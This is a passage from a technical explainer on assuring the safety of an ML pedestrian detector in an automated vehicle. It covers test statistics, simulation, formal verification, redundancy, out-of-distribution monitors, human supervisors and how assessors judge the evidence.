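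Even splitting the range of each of the 6.2 million values in a camera frame in two would create more cells than anyone could test, so engineers have to estimate the sum from a sample. Testing 1,000 variations of one recorded pedestrian also doesn't replace testing on 1,000 different pedestrians. Dong and colleagues developed the method for classification and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle, among other cases. For a pedestrian detector, the method seems better for comparing versions and directing further tests than for proving a rate of one in 2,000.

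### Checking the simulator

Engineers can simulate a child running into the road 10,000 times without endangering anyone, and can repeat the scene exactly with one detail changed. They can simulate how a sensor responds to different materials, feed synthetic images to the detector, or skip the images and test only the braking decision. According to the University of York post, simulation is best for rare or dangerous scenes, while real driving is better for common problems and those that appear only when all the parts work together.

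Betschinske and colleagues judge current models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate to replace road tests completely. Zhao and colleagues propose Risk Estimation Fidelity, a measure of whether synthetic and real tests lead to matching estimates of risk. This is more useful for a safety case than visual realism, because a scene can look convincing to a person and still be much easier for the detector than the real one.

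A practical check is to stage encounters on a track, reproduce each one in the simulator, and compare which people the detector misses. If the track and simulator results agree in all 200 encounters, then by the 3/n rule they could still disagree in up to 1.5% of similar encounters, which is 30 times the detector's allowed miss rate. A million more simulated encounters wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because they don't test whether the simulator matches the track. Simulated results can therefore show where the detector fails, but a claim of one miss in 2,000 still depends on real encounters.

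### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof about every input in a defined set. For a neural network, the usual property is that small changes to an image x₀ don't change the answer:

for every x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε, h(x) = h(x₀).

Formal verification is difficult because there can be so many cases to check. Many networks consist of simple units that are either on or off for a given input. When a verification tool can't determine which state a unit will be in, it may have to split the problem and check both. With 50 undetermined units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

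The National Academies based their assessment largely on an international competition for verification tools, up to its 2023 round. The benchmarks used small images, from 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits to 64 × 64 pixel photographs from TinyImageNet. A high-definition camera frame has about 500 times as many pixels as a TinyImageNet photograph. Precise methods struggled even with small versions of ResNet, a common image network, and the National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind current perception models. They also concluded that existing methods could not feasibly provide meaningful guarantees for foundation models, which are very large, general-purpose models.

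Even a faster verification tool would be limited by the property it checks, because rain or a person bending down changes an image far more than a small ε allows. Some researchers train a generative model to produce realistic changes such as weather, then verify the network against everything that model can produce. The proof holds for real rain only if the generative model represents rain well, so the team would have to validate that model much as it validates a simulator.

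Verification is more practical elsewhere in the vehicle. The University of York post suggests verifying restricted properties of components such as the behaviour planner, and notes that trying to do so can reveal cases missing from the specification. The tracker in the running example reports a person after five detections in ten frames. Ten frames allow only 1,024 patterns of hits and misses, so a tool can check that the software handles each one correctly. This would prove that the tracker follows its rule, but not that five detections is the right number.

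### Estimating collisions from near misses

A test without failures makes no distinction between stopping three metres short of a person and stopping three centimetres short. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first used for events such as floods, uses this information to estimate the frequency of events too rare to observe. Engineers choose a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to the point of collision. Under fairly general conditions, the amount y by which a near miss falls below a chosen threshold follows

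P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ describes how slowly the tail dies out. As ξ approaches 0, this becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose the team stages 2,000 encounters with dummies and turns off the radar brake. In 5% of them, the vehicle stops less than three metres from the dummy, and the curve fits these 100 near misses with σ = 0.65 m and ξ = 0. The estimated probability of hitting the dummy is then 0.05 × e^(−3/0.65), or about one in 2,000, even though the vehicle never hit one. If ξ is 0.1 instead, the estimate is one in 900. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data can't distinguish between these two values of ξ.

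Betschinske and colleagues report that studies of ordinary driving used this method to predict collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from much less driving than a conventional test would need, but that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. More basically, the method assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for a detector that sometimes recognises people slightly late, but not for one that never recognises wheelchair users, because the test would contain either collisions with them or no wheelchair users at all, and so no near misses from which to predict collisions.

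### Using redundancy to reduce testing

BMW's framework takes the system apart instead. In its introductory example, a vehicle brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the person zero, one and two times. The calculation adds one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, so that a sensor without misses doesn't get a failure probability of zero. This gives p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. The system fails when at least two sensors fail:

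P(failure) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit, the team would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. This is a simplified illustration that assumes the sensors fail independently, and BMW did not measure the reduction.

If all three sensors failed together in one encounter in 1,000, the system would fail about 90 times as often as calculated. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters would include such a case. The framework includes an example of this problem, in which radar and lidar both fail to separate a stationary object from its background, and it models known common causes explicitly.

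Most of the saving in test encounters can disappear, as the detector and its radar brake show. Together they are allowed to fail in at most one encounter in 10,000, which would take 30,000 encounters to demonstrate directly. Demonstrating the detector's own limit of one in 2,000 takes only 6,000, but that limit assumes that the radar fails in at most a fifth of the encounters the detector misses. To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs 14 detector misses in which the radar worked every time (0.8¹⁴ is just under 0.05). A detector at its limit produces 14 misses in about 28,000 encounters, which is almost as many as the direct test requires.

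The team can collect detector misses faster by staging difficult encounters, but it then has to argue that the radar behaves the same way in ordinary ones. Most of the reduction in testing therefore has to come from engineering knowledge of why the sensors fail, such as the different physical principles they rely on. Combining separate estimates also reduces confidence. If the team knows the encounter rate, the detector's miss rate and the share of those misses in which the radar also fails with 95% confidence each, it can guarantee only 85% confidence in the result when it multiplies them.

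In sequential testing, engineers evaluate the evidence as it arrives. Rules fixed in advance let the test continue after a failure, so one failure doesn't waste months of work. But sequential testing rarely shortens a test in which no failures occur. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it can be shorter than the failure-free test only if the team accepts more than about a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough. They found no method that can fully replace field tests.

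### Low rates, rare conditions and updates

Testing is harder when the condition is rare. If wheelchair users are involved in one encounter in 1,000, for example, a vehicle would need six billion hours of ordinary driving to meet 6,000 of them. The team can stage the encounters in a few months, but it will probably use the same few wheelchairs and streets repeatedly, so the trials won't be independent. With 100 truly different wheelchair users and no misses, it could claim only that the detector misses at most 3% of them, which is 60 times the limit. The team should report that figure and record the difference between it and the limit as an assurance deficit.

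Updates make the shortage worse because, as Burton points out in the York post, each change to the software or its surroundings restarts the count. A team that retrains the detector every month and tests each version on 6,000 fresh encounters needs 72,000 a year. Teams commonly replay old recordings through the new version, but this works only while the camera and its position stay the same. The developers also learn from each replay, so the recordings gradually become training data. Replay is still good for finding people whom the previous version detected and the new one misses.

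Evidence from the previous version could in principle count towards the next. Bayesian statistics allows this by starting from a prior estimate and updating it with new results, but Betschinske and colleagues found no standard way to turn experience with an earlier system into a prior. They also warn that small changes to a system can alter its behaviour considerably. A team that retrained the detector to find more wheelchair users would have to show that it still finds everyone else, which the old test results can't establish.

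With a few thousand well-chosen test encounters, a team can support a claim that the detector misses a person in about one of every 1,000 or 2,000 encounters in common situations. The vehicle's limit is one failure to brake in 10 million hours, which is far beyond what the team can test directly before release. The rest of the argument depends on how rarely the vehicle has to brake for someone and on what happens when the detector misses that person.

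## Evidence that hazardous behaviour has been found and contained

A detector can pass every test of its safety requirements and still do something dangerous that no requirement covers. Principle 4 therefore requires engineers to look for hazardous behaviour directly and keep it from causing harm. The University of York's *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* recommends this even when developers have worked hard to satisfy every requirement, because components degrade and designs contain errors.

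Hawkins and colleagues distinguish the side effects of design decisions, such as the Boeing 777's return to a faulty accelerometer, from mistakes made during development. Their example of a mistake is from the first Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers. Part of the cause was a number conversion in the software that lost precision. The resulting error grew over time, so a short test would probably not have revealed it.

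### Searching for unknown failures

Engineers can learn little about how a trained model will fail from its parameters, so failure analysis has to start from its outputs. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, suggests using guide words, as in conventional hazard and operability studies. Each guide word names one way an output can be wrong. The table applies the method to the pedestrian detector.

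| Guide word | Output | What the vehicle might do | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No box for a person in the path | Keep moving | Look for patterns among missed people |
| Late | A correct box that arrives after a delay | Brake too late | Time the output with the computer under full load |
| Intermittent | A box that comes and goes | Lose track of the person | Replay recordings through the tracker |
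| Frozen | The same boxes in every frame | Ignore anyone who arrives later | Freeze the camera image during a test drive |
| Extra | A box around a person on a poster | Stop for nothing | Drive past posters, statues and reflections |

Some of these failures occur even if the model works perfectly. If the camera repeats an old frame, for example, the detector will correctly find the people in that frame. Engineers therefore have to stress-test the whole system. They can run it for several days without a restart, which might reveal an error like the Patriot's. They can also disable a camera, restart the vehicle and check that it still treats the camera as faulty. The analysis should include operators too. A remote operator who dismisses a plastic bag as harmless might cause the tracker to ignore the child running after it.

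Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of products containing ML rarely use such methods, which are slow and depend on experienced safety engineers. They propose having large language models do part of the analysis while people oversee the critical steps. A language model could add possible failures to the list with little effort, but engineers would still have to find out which ones can happen in their vehicle.

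Adelard describes unwanted patterns of AI behaviour as pathologies, which have causes and sometimes symptoms. In the pedestrian detector, the cause might be a training set in which most people are on zebra crossings. The pathology is that the network relies on the stripes, and a symptom might be a detection box that flickers as someone steps off the crossing. Adelard warns that some pathologies have no observable symptoms. For example, the detector may never draw a box around someone who crosses away from the stripes.

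### Scattered and clustered misses

Suppose three detectors each miss 10 people in 20,000 test encounters. Each has an average miss rate of one in 2,000, which is the limit.

| Where the 10 misses occur | Miss rate there | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all 20,000 encounters | 1 in 2,000 | Rely on the radar brake |
| All among 100 encounters with wheelchair users | 1 in 10 | Add training images and correct the labels |
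| All among 400 encounters in low sun | 1 in 40 | Use a light sensor to slow the vehicle |

The second detector misses wheelchair users at 200 times the permitted rate. The third endangers everyone the vehicle meets on a clear evening, but its failures are easier to contain because a simple sensor can detect low sun, whereas no simple sensor can detect a wheelchair.

Even a small cluster can be informative. If the misses were scattered, the probability that two or more of the ten would involve wheelchair users, who make up 0.5% of the encounters, would be

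1 − 0.995¹⁰ − 10 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹ ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. Two such misses therefore justify an investigation. However, a team that checks 100 separate groups of this size has about a 10% chance of finding such a cluster by luck. It can test its suspicion by filming the same person at the same place with and without a wheelchair. For groups that nobody has defined, the team can sort pictures of the missed people by similarity and look for what they have in common.

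It helps to sort the errors by their effect on the vehicle first, because a long list of harmless errors can hide a few dangerous ones. For example, the tests in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* count a predicted box as a false detection if it overlaps the correct box too little, even when the vehicle would be right to brake for the person inside it.

### What a safety monitor can check

A safety monitor is a separate mechanism, usually conventional software, that detects unsafe conditions or outputs and brings the system to a safe state. Adelard divides monitors for AI into three kinds:

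| Monitor | Example for the pedestrian detector | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Environment: are the inputs within the expected range? | Sensors for light and rain, and a check for dirt on the lens | A wheelchair user on a clear day |
| Health: does the model's internal state look normal? | A measure of how stable its answers are | An answer that is stable but wrong |
| Behaviour: do the outputs stay within safe limits? | An alarm when a box vanishes but the radar echo remains | A person whom neither sensor has detected |

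A conventional monitor can't check whether every output is correct. As Adelard points out, if it could, designers would use it in place of the AI. It has to check something simpler, as the radar brake does when it detects that something solid is too close ahead without determining whether it is a person.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include a template for monitors among their safety case templates. They keep ML out of the monitors and recovery functions because these need more assurance than the component they protect. Designers can then provide that assurance with ordinary evidence, such as specifications, design documents and test reports.

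The monitor also needs limits to enforce. Adelard distinguishes a safe region, where the system causes no danger, from an effective region, where it is known to work. A vehicle parked in dense fog is in the safe region but outside the effective one. Normal operation should stay within both. Limits are hard to set for a learned component because its effective region has no clear boundary. The detector may work in light rain and in heavier rain but fail at some combination of rain and street lighting in between.

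### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a new input differs from the training data. SMIRK, the emergency braking system, uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image by almost 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, it should reconstruct similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its score is the average squared difference between the original image x and the reconstruction x̂:

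s(x) = (1/d) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where d is the number of values in the image. SMIRK rejects an image if the score is above 0.004. Other methods measure distances within the original network or use its output scores.

To see how the threshold works, suppose a similar system for the pedestrian detector produces one score per second. The scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.0005 for familiar scenes, and a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for unfamiliar ones. If 1% of driving time is unfamiliar, an hour contains 36 unfamiliar seconds and 3,564 familiar ones.

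| Threshold | Unfamiliar seconds missed per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.4 (7%) | 565 | 6% |
| 0.0030 | 5.7 (16%) | 81 | 27% |
| 0.0035 | 11.1 (31%) | 5 | 84% |

The right threshold depends on what the vehicle does after an alarm. Five false alarms an hour may be tolerable if the vehicle only slows down, but not if it makes an emergency stop. To reduce false alarms to one in 100 hours, the team would have to raise the threshold to about 0.0043, and the system would then miss about 60% of unfamiliar scenes. Requiring several alarms in a row would also reduce false alarms but would delay the response.

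A scene can also be unfamiliar without being dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling may trigger an alarm although it does not affect the robot's ability to avoid obstacles. A failure that triggers no alarm is worse, and this can happen when an input closely resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats monitoring for unfamiliar data and monitoring for likely model errors as separate tasks.

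The alarm's effect on safety can be small. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000, and 40% of those misses occur in unfamiliar scenes. With the middle threshold, the alarm covers 84% of the misses in unfamiliar scenes, or about a third of all misses. Even if the vehicle responds safely to every alarm, it fails to protect about one person in 1,500. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would only improve this to about one in 1,700, short of the required one in 2,000.

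*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much a monitor improves safety, how much hazard remains and how much useful operation the monitor prevents. Dario and colleagues also want common, safety-oriented measures so that engineers can compare different kinds of monitor, and they illustrate their approach with runway detection during landing. In the pedestrian example, the middle threshold covers about a third of the misses, leaves two thirds and raises 81 false alarms an hour.

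The response to an alarm can be hazardous. When SMIRK rejects an object, it does not brake for it, because rejection is meant to prevent stops for objects such as cones. A rejected object stays rejected whatever later frames show. This policy relies on SMIRK's restricted domain, where only one object appears in each scenario. On a city street, rejecting someone because of a single frame showing their unusual coat could keep SMIRK from braking for that person for the rest of the encounter.

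An out-of-distribution detector therefore needs evidence of its own:

- A measurable requirement. Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the false alarm rate allowed at a given detection rate.
- Tests on unfamiliar scenes that nobody used to set the threshold, including some that look almost familiar. Results depend heavily on which scenes the testers choose.
- The share of the pedestrian detector's actual misses that trigger an alarm.
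- The longest time it takes on the vehicle's computer. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times at all.
- Results at every distance where the vehicle relies on it. SMIRK switches its detector off for objects closer than 10 metres because the results there were highly unreliable.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors yet. The developers can still use the alarms to slow the vehicle and choose recordings for further study, but they should measure the risk of collision before claiming to have lowered it.

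### Estimating uncertainty while driving

The pedestrian detector gives each box a confidence score, which is a simple warning sign but a limited one. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns that networks can be wrong with high confidence, and *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this confidence can be 100%. Adelard says that nobody should interpret such scores as probabilities or use them in reliability calculations. A more basic limitation is that a person the detector misses has no box, and therefore no score.

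Bloomfield and colleagues describe two better measures. In the first, the network learns to produce a confidence value c along with its prediction P. During training, the loss function is applied to

cP + (1 − c)T,

where T is the correct answer. A lower c gives the network more help from T but adds a penalty, so it learns to lower c where P is likely to be wrong. Developers have to recalibrate the threshold for c whenever they change the model. The second measure makes small changes to the features that most influence the answer, and calculates how often the answer stays the same. This reveals unstable answers but not stable mistakes. A detector that has learned to ignore wheelchair users may ignore them in every altered image.

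*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a Bayesian network for a self-parking car. The network combines uncertainty about the model and data with measurements of light, fog and rain, and represents how these factors influence each other. It continually updates the estimated probability that the object detector is working correctly, and the uncertainty of that estimate. A vehicle could use these estimates to slow down before anyone appears.

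They also use simulation results to refine the limits of the operational design domain automatically. Their example shows why engineers have to review such limits. In heavy rain, under one lighting condition and at speeds above 57 km/h, the rules place the car inside its domain when visibility is below about 2.6 km and outside it when visibility is better, which is the opposite of what an engineer would expect.

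### When a monitor can compensate for a weaker model

Developers can use a monitor to justify accepting weaker evidence for the model only if the monitor detects danger independently of the model and early enough for the vehicle to respond.

A monitor trained on the same images as the detector may not be independent of it. Suppose the training images include wheelchair users, but the labellers drew no boxes around them. The detector learns to ignore them, while the autoencoder learns to reconstruct them and treats them as familiar. The same labelling mistake then causes the detector to miss wheelchair users and the monitor to raise no alarm. The detector and monitor would also depend on the same camera. The radar brake avoids these problems, but it can still fail to brake for the same child between parked cars.

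Timing is just as important. At 50 km/h, the vehicle has to start responding within one second of a person coming into view. If the monitor waits one second for the detector and then takes another half second to decide, the vehicle responds too late and hits the person at about 33 km/h. The monitor therefore has to work in parallel with the detector, and the safety evidence for the monitor has to include the worst-case delay from the first sensor reading to the brakes.

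A monitor that acts before the encounter gives the vehicle more time to respond. If the vehicle has already slowed to 30 km/h because a light sensor detected low sun, it has more than three seconds.

Bloomfield and colleagues mention several fallback manoeuvres, including slowing down, correcting the course, halting temporarily and aborting the journey. None of these is safe everywhere. A vehicle that stops on tram tracks to avoid one hazard creates another, and one that pulls over in fog needs to detect cyclists beside it with sensors the fog may have impaired. The team therefore has to test each manoeuvre in the conditions that trigger it. Bloomfield and colleagues also list overzealous monitors as a threat to the safety case because the monitors' interventions can make the wider system unsafe.

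### Human supervisors

When a monitor finds a problem that the system can't resolve, designers often hand control to a person. Adelard notes that this works only if the person can tell when to intervene and has time to bring the system to a safe state. If the system misses a pedestrian, a remote operator would have to notice that the video shows no box around them, decide that this is an error and apply the brakes. If that takes three seconds, the vehicle travels 42 metres, which is more than the distance at which the pedestrian came into view.

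More experience with the system doesn't necessarily help. Adelard warns that people who have seen an AI system succeed on easy cases may trust it on difficult ones. They may also start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. With the middle threshold in the table above, the operator would get a false alarm about every 44 seconds. Adelard also notes that organisations often put a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they may have had no practical way to spot.

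People are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to send vehicles out when fog is forecast or whether a vehicle may continue after an emergency stop. If the safety case relies on operators for anything faster, it needs results from trials with real operators, because a written instruction to stay alert doesn't show that they do. The team can insert failures late in a long, uneventful shift and record how many the operators notice and how quickly they respond.

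### The failures that remain

Some errors will remain after this work, and current methods can't reliably determine what triggers them or how often they will occur. Although the detector's errors are repeatable, Adelard considers it essentially impossible to analyse systematically which inputs cause failure, so it is more practical to treat failures as random. This lets engineers estimate an overall failure rate, but not identify the conditions a monitor should detect.

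A statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough idea of how much the search has overlooked. If a team investigates n misses from representative driving, and n₁ of them have a triggering condition that occurs only once in the sample, then

P(the next miss has a new triggering condition) ≈ n₁/n.

With 40 misses and 10 conditions that each occur once, the probability that the next miss comes from a new condition is about 25%. Monitors designed for the known conditions would cover at most about three quarters of future misses. The estimate depends on how the team defines a condition, since low sun on a wet road could count as one condition or two. At one miss in 2,000 encounters, collecting 40 misses takes about 80,000 encounters, and this number grows as the detector improves.

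## Judging whether the evidence is good enough

Every item in the pedestrian detector's file has a known weakness. The hazard review can miss hazards, the coverage table has little data in some cells, and the 6,000 staged encounters happened at only 60 locations. An assessor has to decide whether the items together give the required confidence. For this detector, that means the remaining doubt is unlikely to lead it to violate its safety requirements.

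Hawkins and colleagues judge evidence by its appropriateness and trustworthiness. Appropriateness is how well a type of evidence, at its best, can support a claim. Trustworthiness is how far a particular item achieves that potential, which depends on how rigorously people produced it. Even a flawless test report is inappropriate evidence that a hazard list is complete. An outside review is appropriate for that claim, but it isn't trustworthy if the reviewers had only one afternoon and no experience with vehicles.

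### Appropriateness

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, compare the limits of each type of evidence for different kinds of claim. Their comparison is for conventional software. Two of the claims matter most here:

| Type of evidence | Claim that a requirement is met | Claim that detailed requirements preserve the original |
|---|---|---|
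| Testing | Shows that each test case gives the required output, but the cases may be insufficient | No role |
| Analysis | Can cover every input, if its assumptions about the software and hardware are accurate | Can show that the two versions are equivalent, under similar assumptions |
| Review | Finds mistakes, but can't directly show that the requirement is met | Checks equivalence, but subjectively |
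| Field experience | Reveals errors, but perhaps not all of them, and perhaps in a different environment | No role |

For an ML component, analysis loses most of its strength because formal verification can't yet handle large perception networks. Testing, however, gains a role in the last column. If testers write their own labels from the safety requirement and the detector then misses wheelchair users, the test shows that the training data doesn't capture the requirement's intent. The test can't show this if the testers reuse the developers' labelling guide.

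The particular item also has to fit the claim. Hawkins and Kelly check its relevance, its context and assumptions, its coverage and its depth, meaning the level of design detail it addresses. For the detector's test report, the assessor could ask:

- Did the testers use the version of the model that the vehicle will carry?
- Did the detector process ten frames a second, as the calculation assumed, or eight?
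- How many different people, places and nights did the test include?
- Did the testers record what the detector did, or only that the vehicle stopped? If the radar brake stopped it, the result is no evidence about the detector.

### Trustworthiness

Hawkins and colleagues list five main factors that affect trustworthiness: independence, personnel, methodology, the level of audit and review, and tools. To find weaknesses, Hawkins and Kelly treat the production of evidence as a process and apply guide words to its inputs, much as engineers do in a hazard study. "Less" applied to people, for example, means testers without enough competence. Here the five factors are applied to the detector's test:

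| Factor | What could go wrong | What the assessor can request |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The developers choose the test recordings | A record of who chose them and who has had access |
| Personnel | Labellers don't know that someone lying in the road counts as a pedestrian | Their results on a set of difficult images |
| Methodology | Testers repeat doubtful runs until the detector passes | A plan dated before the test, and a list of every run |
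| Audit and review | Nobody compares the report with the recordings | A recount of a random sample by an outsider |
| Tools | The scoring software counts a box around the wrong person as a success | Its results on recordings with deliberately planted misses |

Each answer is also evidence that someone could question, so the assessor has to decide when to stop. Under Principle 4+1, that depends on the risk, and the checks should be most thorough where a wrong result could do the most harm. An error in the scoring software could invalidate the whole test, so it is worth planting a few misses to see whether the software records them, even if other checks have to wait.

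When the assessor finds an assurance deficit, the team has two main options. It can strengthen the direct support for the claim by adding a different type of evidence or changing the claim, or it can supply backing evidence, which shows why an existing item deserves more confidence. For example, if the assessor doubts that staged encounters resemble real ones, the team could compare them with recordings from ordinary streets as backing evidence. A narrower claim may be quicker to support, but Hawkins and Kelly point out that the claims above it may then no longer hold.

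### A judgement for each principle

The assessor can now go through the file principle by principle. This is one possible result for the detector:

| Principle | Main evidence | Appropriate? | Trustworthy? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard log and outside review | Yes, though it can't prove completeness | Yes, the file includes objections and answers | Yes |
| 2 | Coverage table, labelling guide and training log | Yes | Partly, because nobody has searched whole images for unlabelled people | No |
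| 3 | 6,000 staged encounters without a miss | Yes, for common situations | Partly, because the testers used the developers' labelling guide | No |
| 4 | Failure analysis and radar trials | Yes, for known failures | Yes, a separate team ran them | Yes, if the radar trials covered hidden children |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake because a strong hazard review can't make up for bad labels. The rows also depend on each other, since the testers reused the developers' labelling guide. Any gap in the guide undermines both the evidence under Principle 2 and the test under Principle 3, so the team should check the labels before it pays for more encounters.

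### Making the argument inspectable

An assessor can check every document without learning why the documents are supposed to demonstrate safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* identifies this as a weakness of relying on standards, which leave the argument from the required documents to safety implicit. This becomes a problem when an assumption behind the standard no longer holds, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple.

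Goal structuring notation (GSN) and claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) are two notations that make the argument explicit. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how the author divides it into smaller claims, and a solution is the evidence supporting the smallest claims. One kind of arrow shows support, and another attaches context and assumptions. CAE uses different symbols for much the same structure. In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues write that developers can use such notations to work out which evidence they need, and reviewers can use them to judge whether the evidence is complete.

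Part of the detector's argument in GSN might contain:

- Goal: the detector misses at most one person in 2,000 encounters in each group.
- Strategy: argue separately for each group in the hazard log.
- Assumption: the radar fails in at most a fifth of the encounters that the detector misses.
- Sub-goal: the detector misses at most one wheelchair user in 2,000.
- Solution: a test with 100 different wheelchair users and no misses.

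A reviewer can see that the last two elements don't match, because 100 trials without a miss only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 3%. In a long written report, the claim and the test result might be many pages apart.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, note that the meaning of GSN diagrams is still largely informal. Two arrows into a goal can mean that it needs both supports or that either is sufficient, and the notation doesn't specify how to treat items that depend on each other. Authors can add a separate confidence argument to the diagram. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe an approach that attaches one where the main argument relies on context, relies on an item of evidence or draws an inference.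 At each point, the author has to give grounds for the assertion, identify the remaining doubts and explain why they aren't serious enough to cause concern.

### A recall of 99.5% and the doubts behind it

Some researchers go further and calculate confidence. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use a method called subjective logic to judge how far quantitative evidence supports the safety requirements on an ML component. To see how such a calculation works, suppose that a component has to achieve a recall of at least 98%. In the test it finds 39,800 objects and misses 200, a recall of 99.5%. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is

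0.995 ± 1.96 × √(0.995 × 0.005 / 40,000), or about 99.43% to 99.57%.

This is well above the target. But the interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that every label is right and that the test data represent real use. Suppose someone then checks 1,000 labels and finds 997 correct. The only evidence for representativeness is a supplier's figure of 99.5%, with no explanation of how the supplier obtained it.

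Subjective logic can include these doubts. It expresses an opinion about a claim as four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. The first three add up to 1, and uncertainty is the part that the evidence leaves uncommitted. The base rate is the probability one would assign to the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas for r observations in favour of a claim and s against it:

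b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

expected value = b + a × u

W is a prior weight, normally 2, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. More observations reduce u. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability curve, a beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, which gives the confidence interval.

The calculation for the example has four steps:

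1. The test gives b = 39,800 / 40,002 = 0.99495, d = 0.00500 and u = 0.00005.
2. The label check gives a belief of 997 / 1,002 = 0.99501 that the labels are right.
3. The supplier's figure has no counts behind it. One way to express this is a belief of 0.99, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.01, which has an expected value of 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 99.5%.
4. Trust discounting combines the opinions. It multiplies the belief and disbelief from the test by the belief in the labels and the belief in representativeness, and whatever is left becomes uncertainty:

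b = 0.99 × 0.99501 × 0.99495 ≈ 0.9801

d = 0.99 × 0.99501 × 0.00500 ≈ 0.0049

u = 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0049 = 0.0150

expected value = 0.9801 + 0.5 × 0.0150 = 0.9876

The estimate falls from 99.5% to 98.76%, which is still above the target, but the lower confidence bound drops below it.

| Doubts included | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
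| Labels as well | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Representativeness as well | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

A test with only about 131 observations would leave the same uncertainty of 0.015. Doubts about the labels and data have cancelled nearly all the benefit of the other 39,869 observations, so running 40,000 more tests would change almost nothing. If someone established beyond doubt that the data were representative, the lower bound would return to 98.2% and the component would pass, so the team should investigate the supplier's figure first.

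The pedestrian detector's limit is far stricter. It allows one miss in 2,000 encounters, a recall of 99.95%. Even with a perfect test and perfectly representative data, the team would have to check about 2,000 labels without finding an error before the expected value reached that level, and several thousand more before the lower bound did.

### How much depends on the method

The figure of 98.76% is less exact than it looks. Changing the base rate from 0.5 to 0 would give an expected recall of 98.0%, and changing it to 1 would give 99.5%. If the assessor took the supplier's 99.5% directly as a belief of 0.995, the expected value would be 99.0% and the lower bound about 97.2%, so the component would still fail, but by less.

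A simple worst-case calculation gives a different verdict. Suppose the supplier's figure means that 99.5% of real cases resemble the test data, and assume that the component misses all the others. Assume also that every wrong label hides a miss. With the two counts taken at their upper 95% limits, the total miss rate is

0.56% from the test + 0.77% from the labels + 0.5% from unfamiliar cases ≈ 1.8%.

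Recall would then be at least 98.2%, and the component would pass. But this calculation assumes the supplier's figure is correct. If only 99.3% of real cases resembled the test data, the component would fail by this method too. With both methods, the decision depends on a number nobody has explained, and knowing this is more useful to an assessor than either percentage.

"99.5% representative" has no agreed meaning. It could mean the share of listed conditions that appear in the data, the share of real driving that those conditions account for, or someone's degree of confidence. A data set can include 99.5% of the conditions on a list and still lack the one where most accidents happen.

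### Defeaters

Assessors can also look for reasons why the argument might be wrong. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step of the argument or an item of evidence. For the detector, defeaters might include:

| Defeater | Target | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling guide leaves out wheelchair users | Evidence: the test report | Relabel the recordings from the safety requirement and score them again |
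| The 100 encounters at each place share the same lighting | Inference: from 6,000 trials to one miss in 2,000 | Stage encounters at many more places |
| People also lie in the road after a fall | Claim: the requirement covers everyone in the vehicle's path | Add them to the requirement, the data and the tests |

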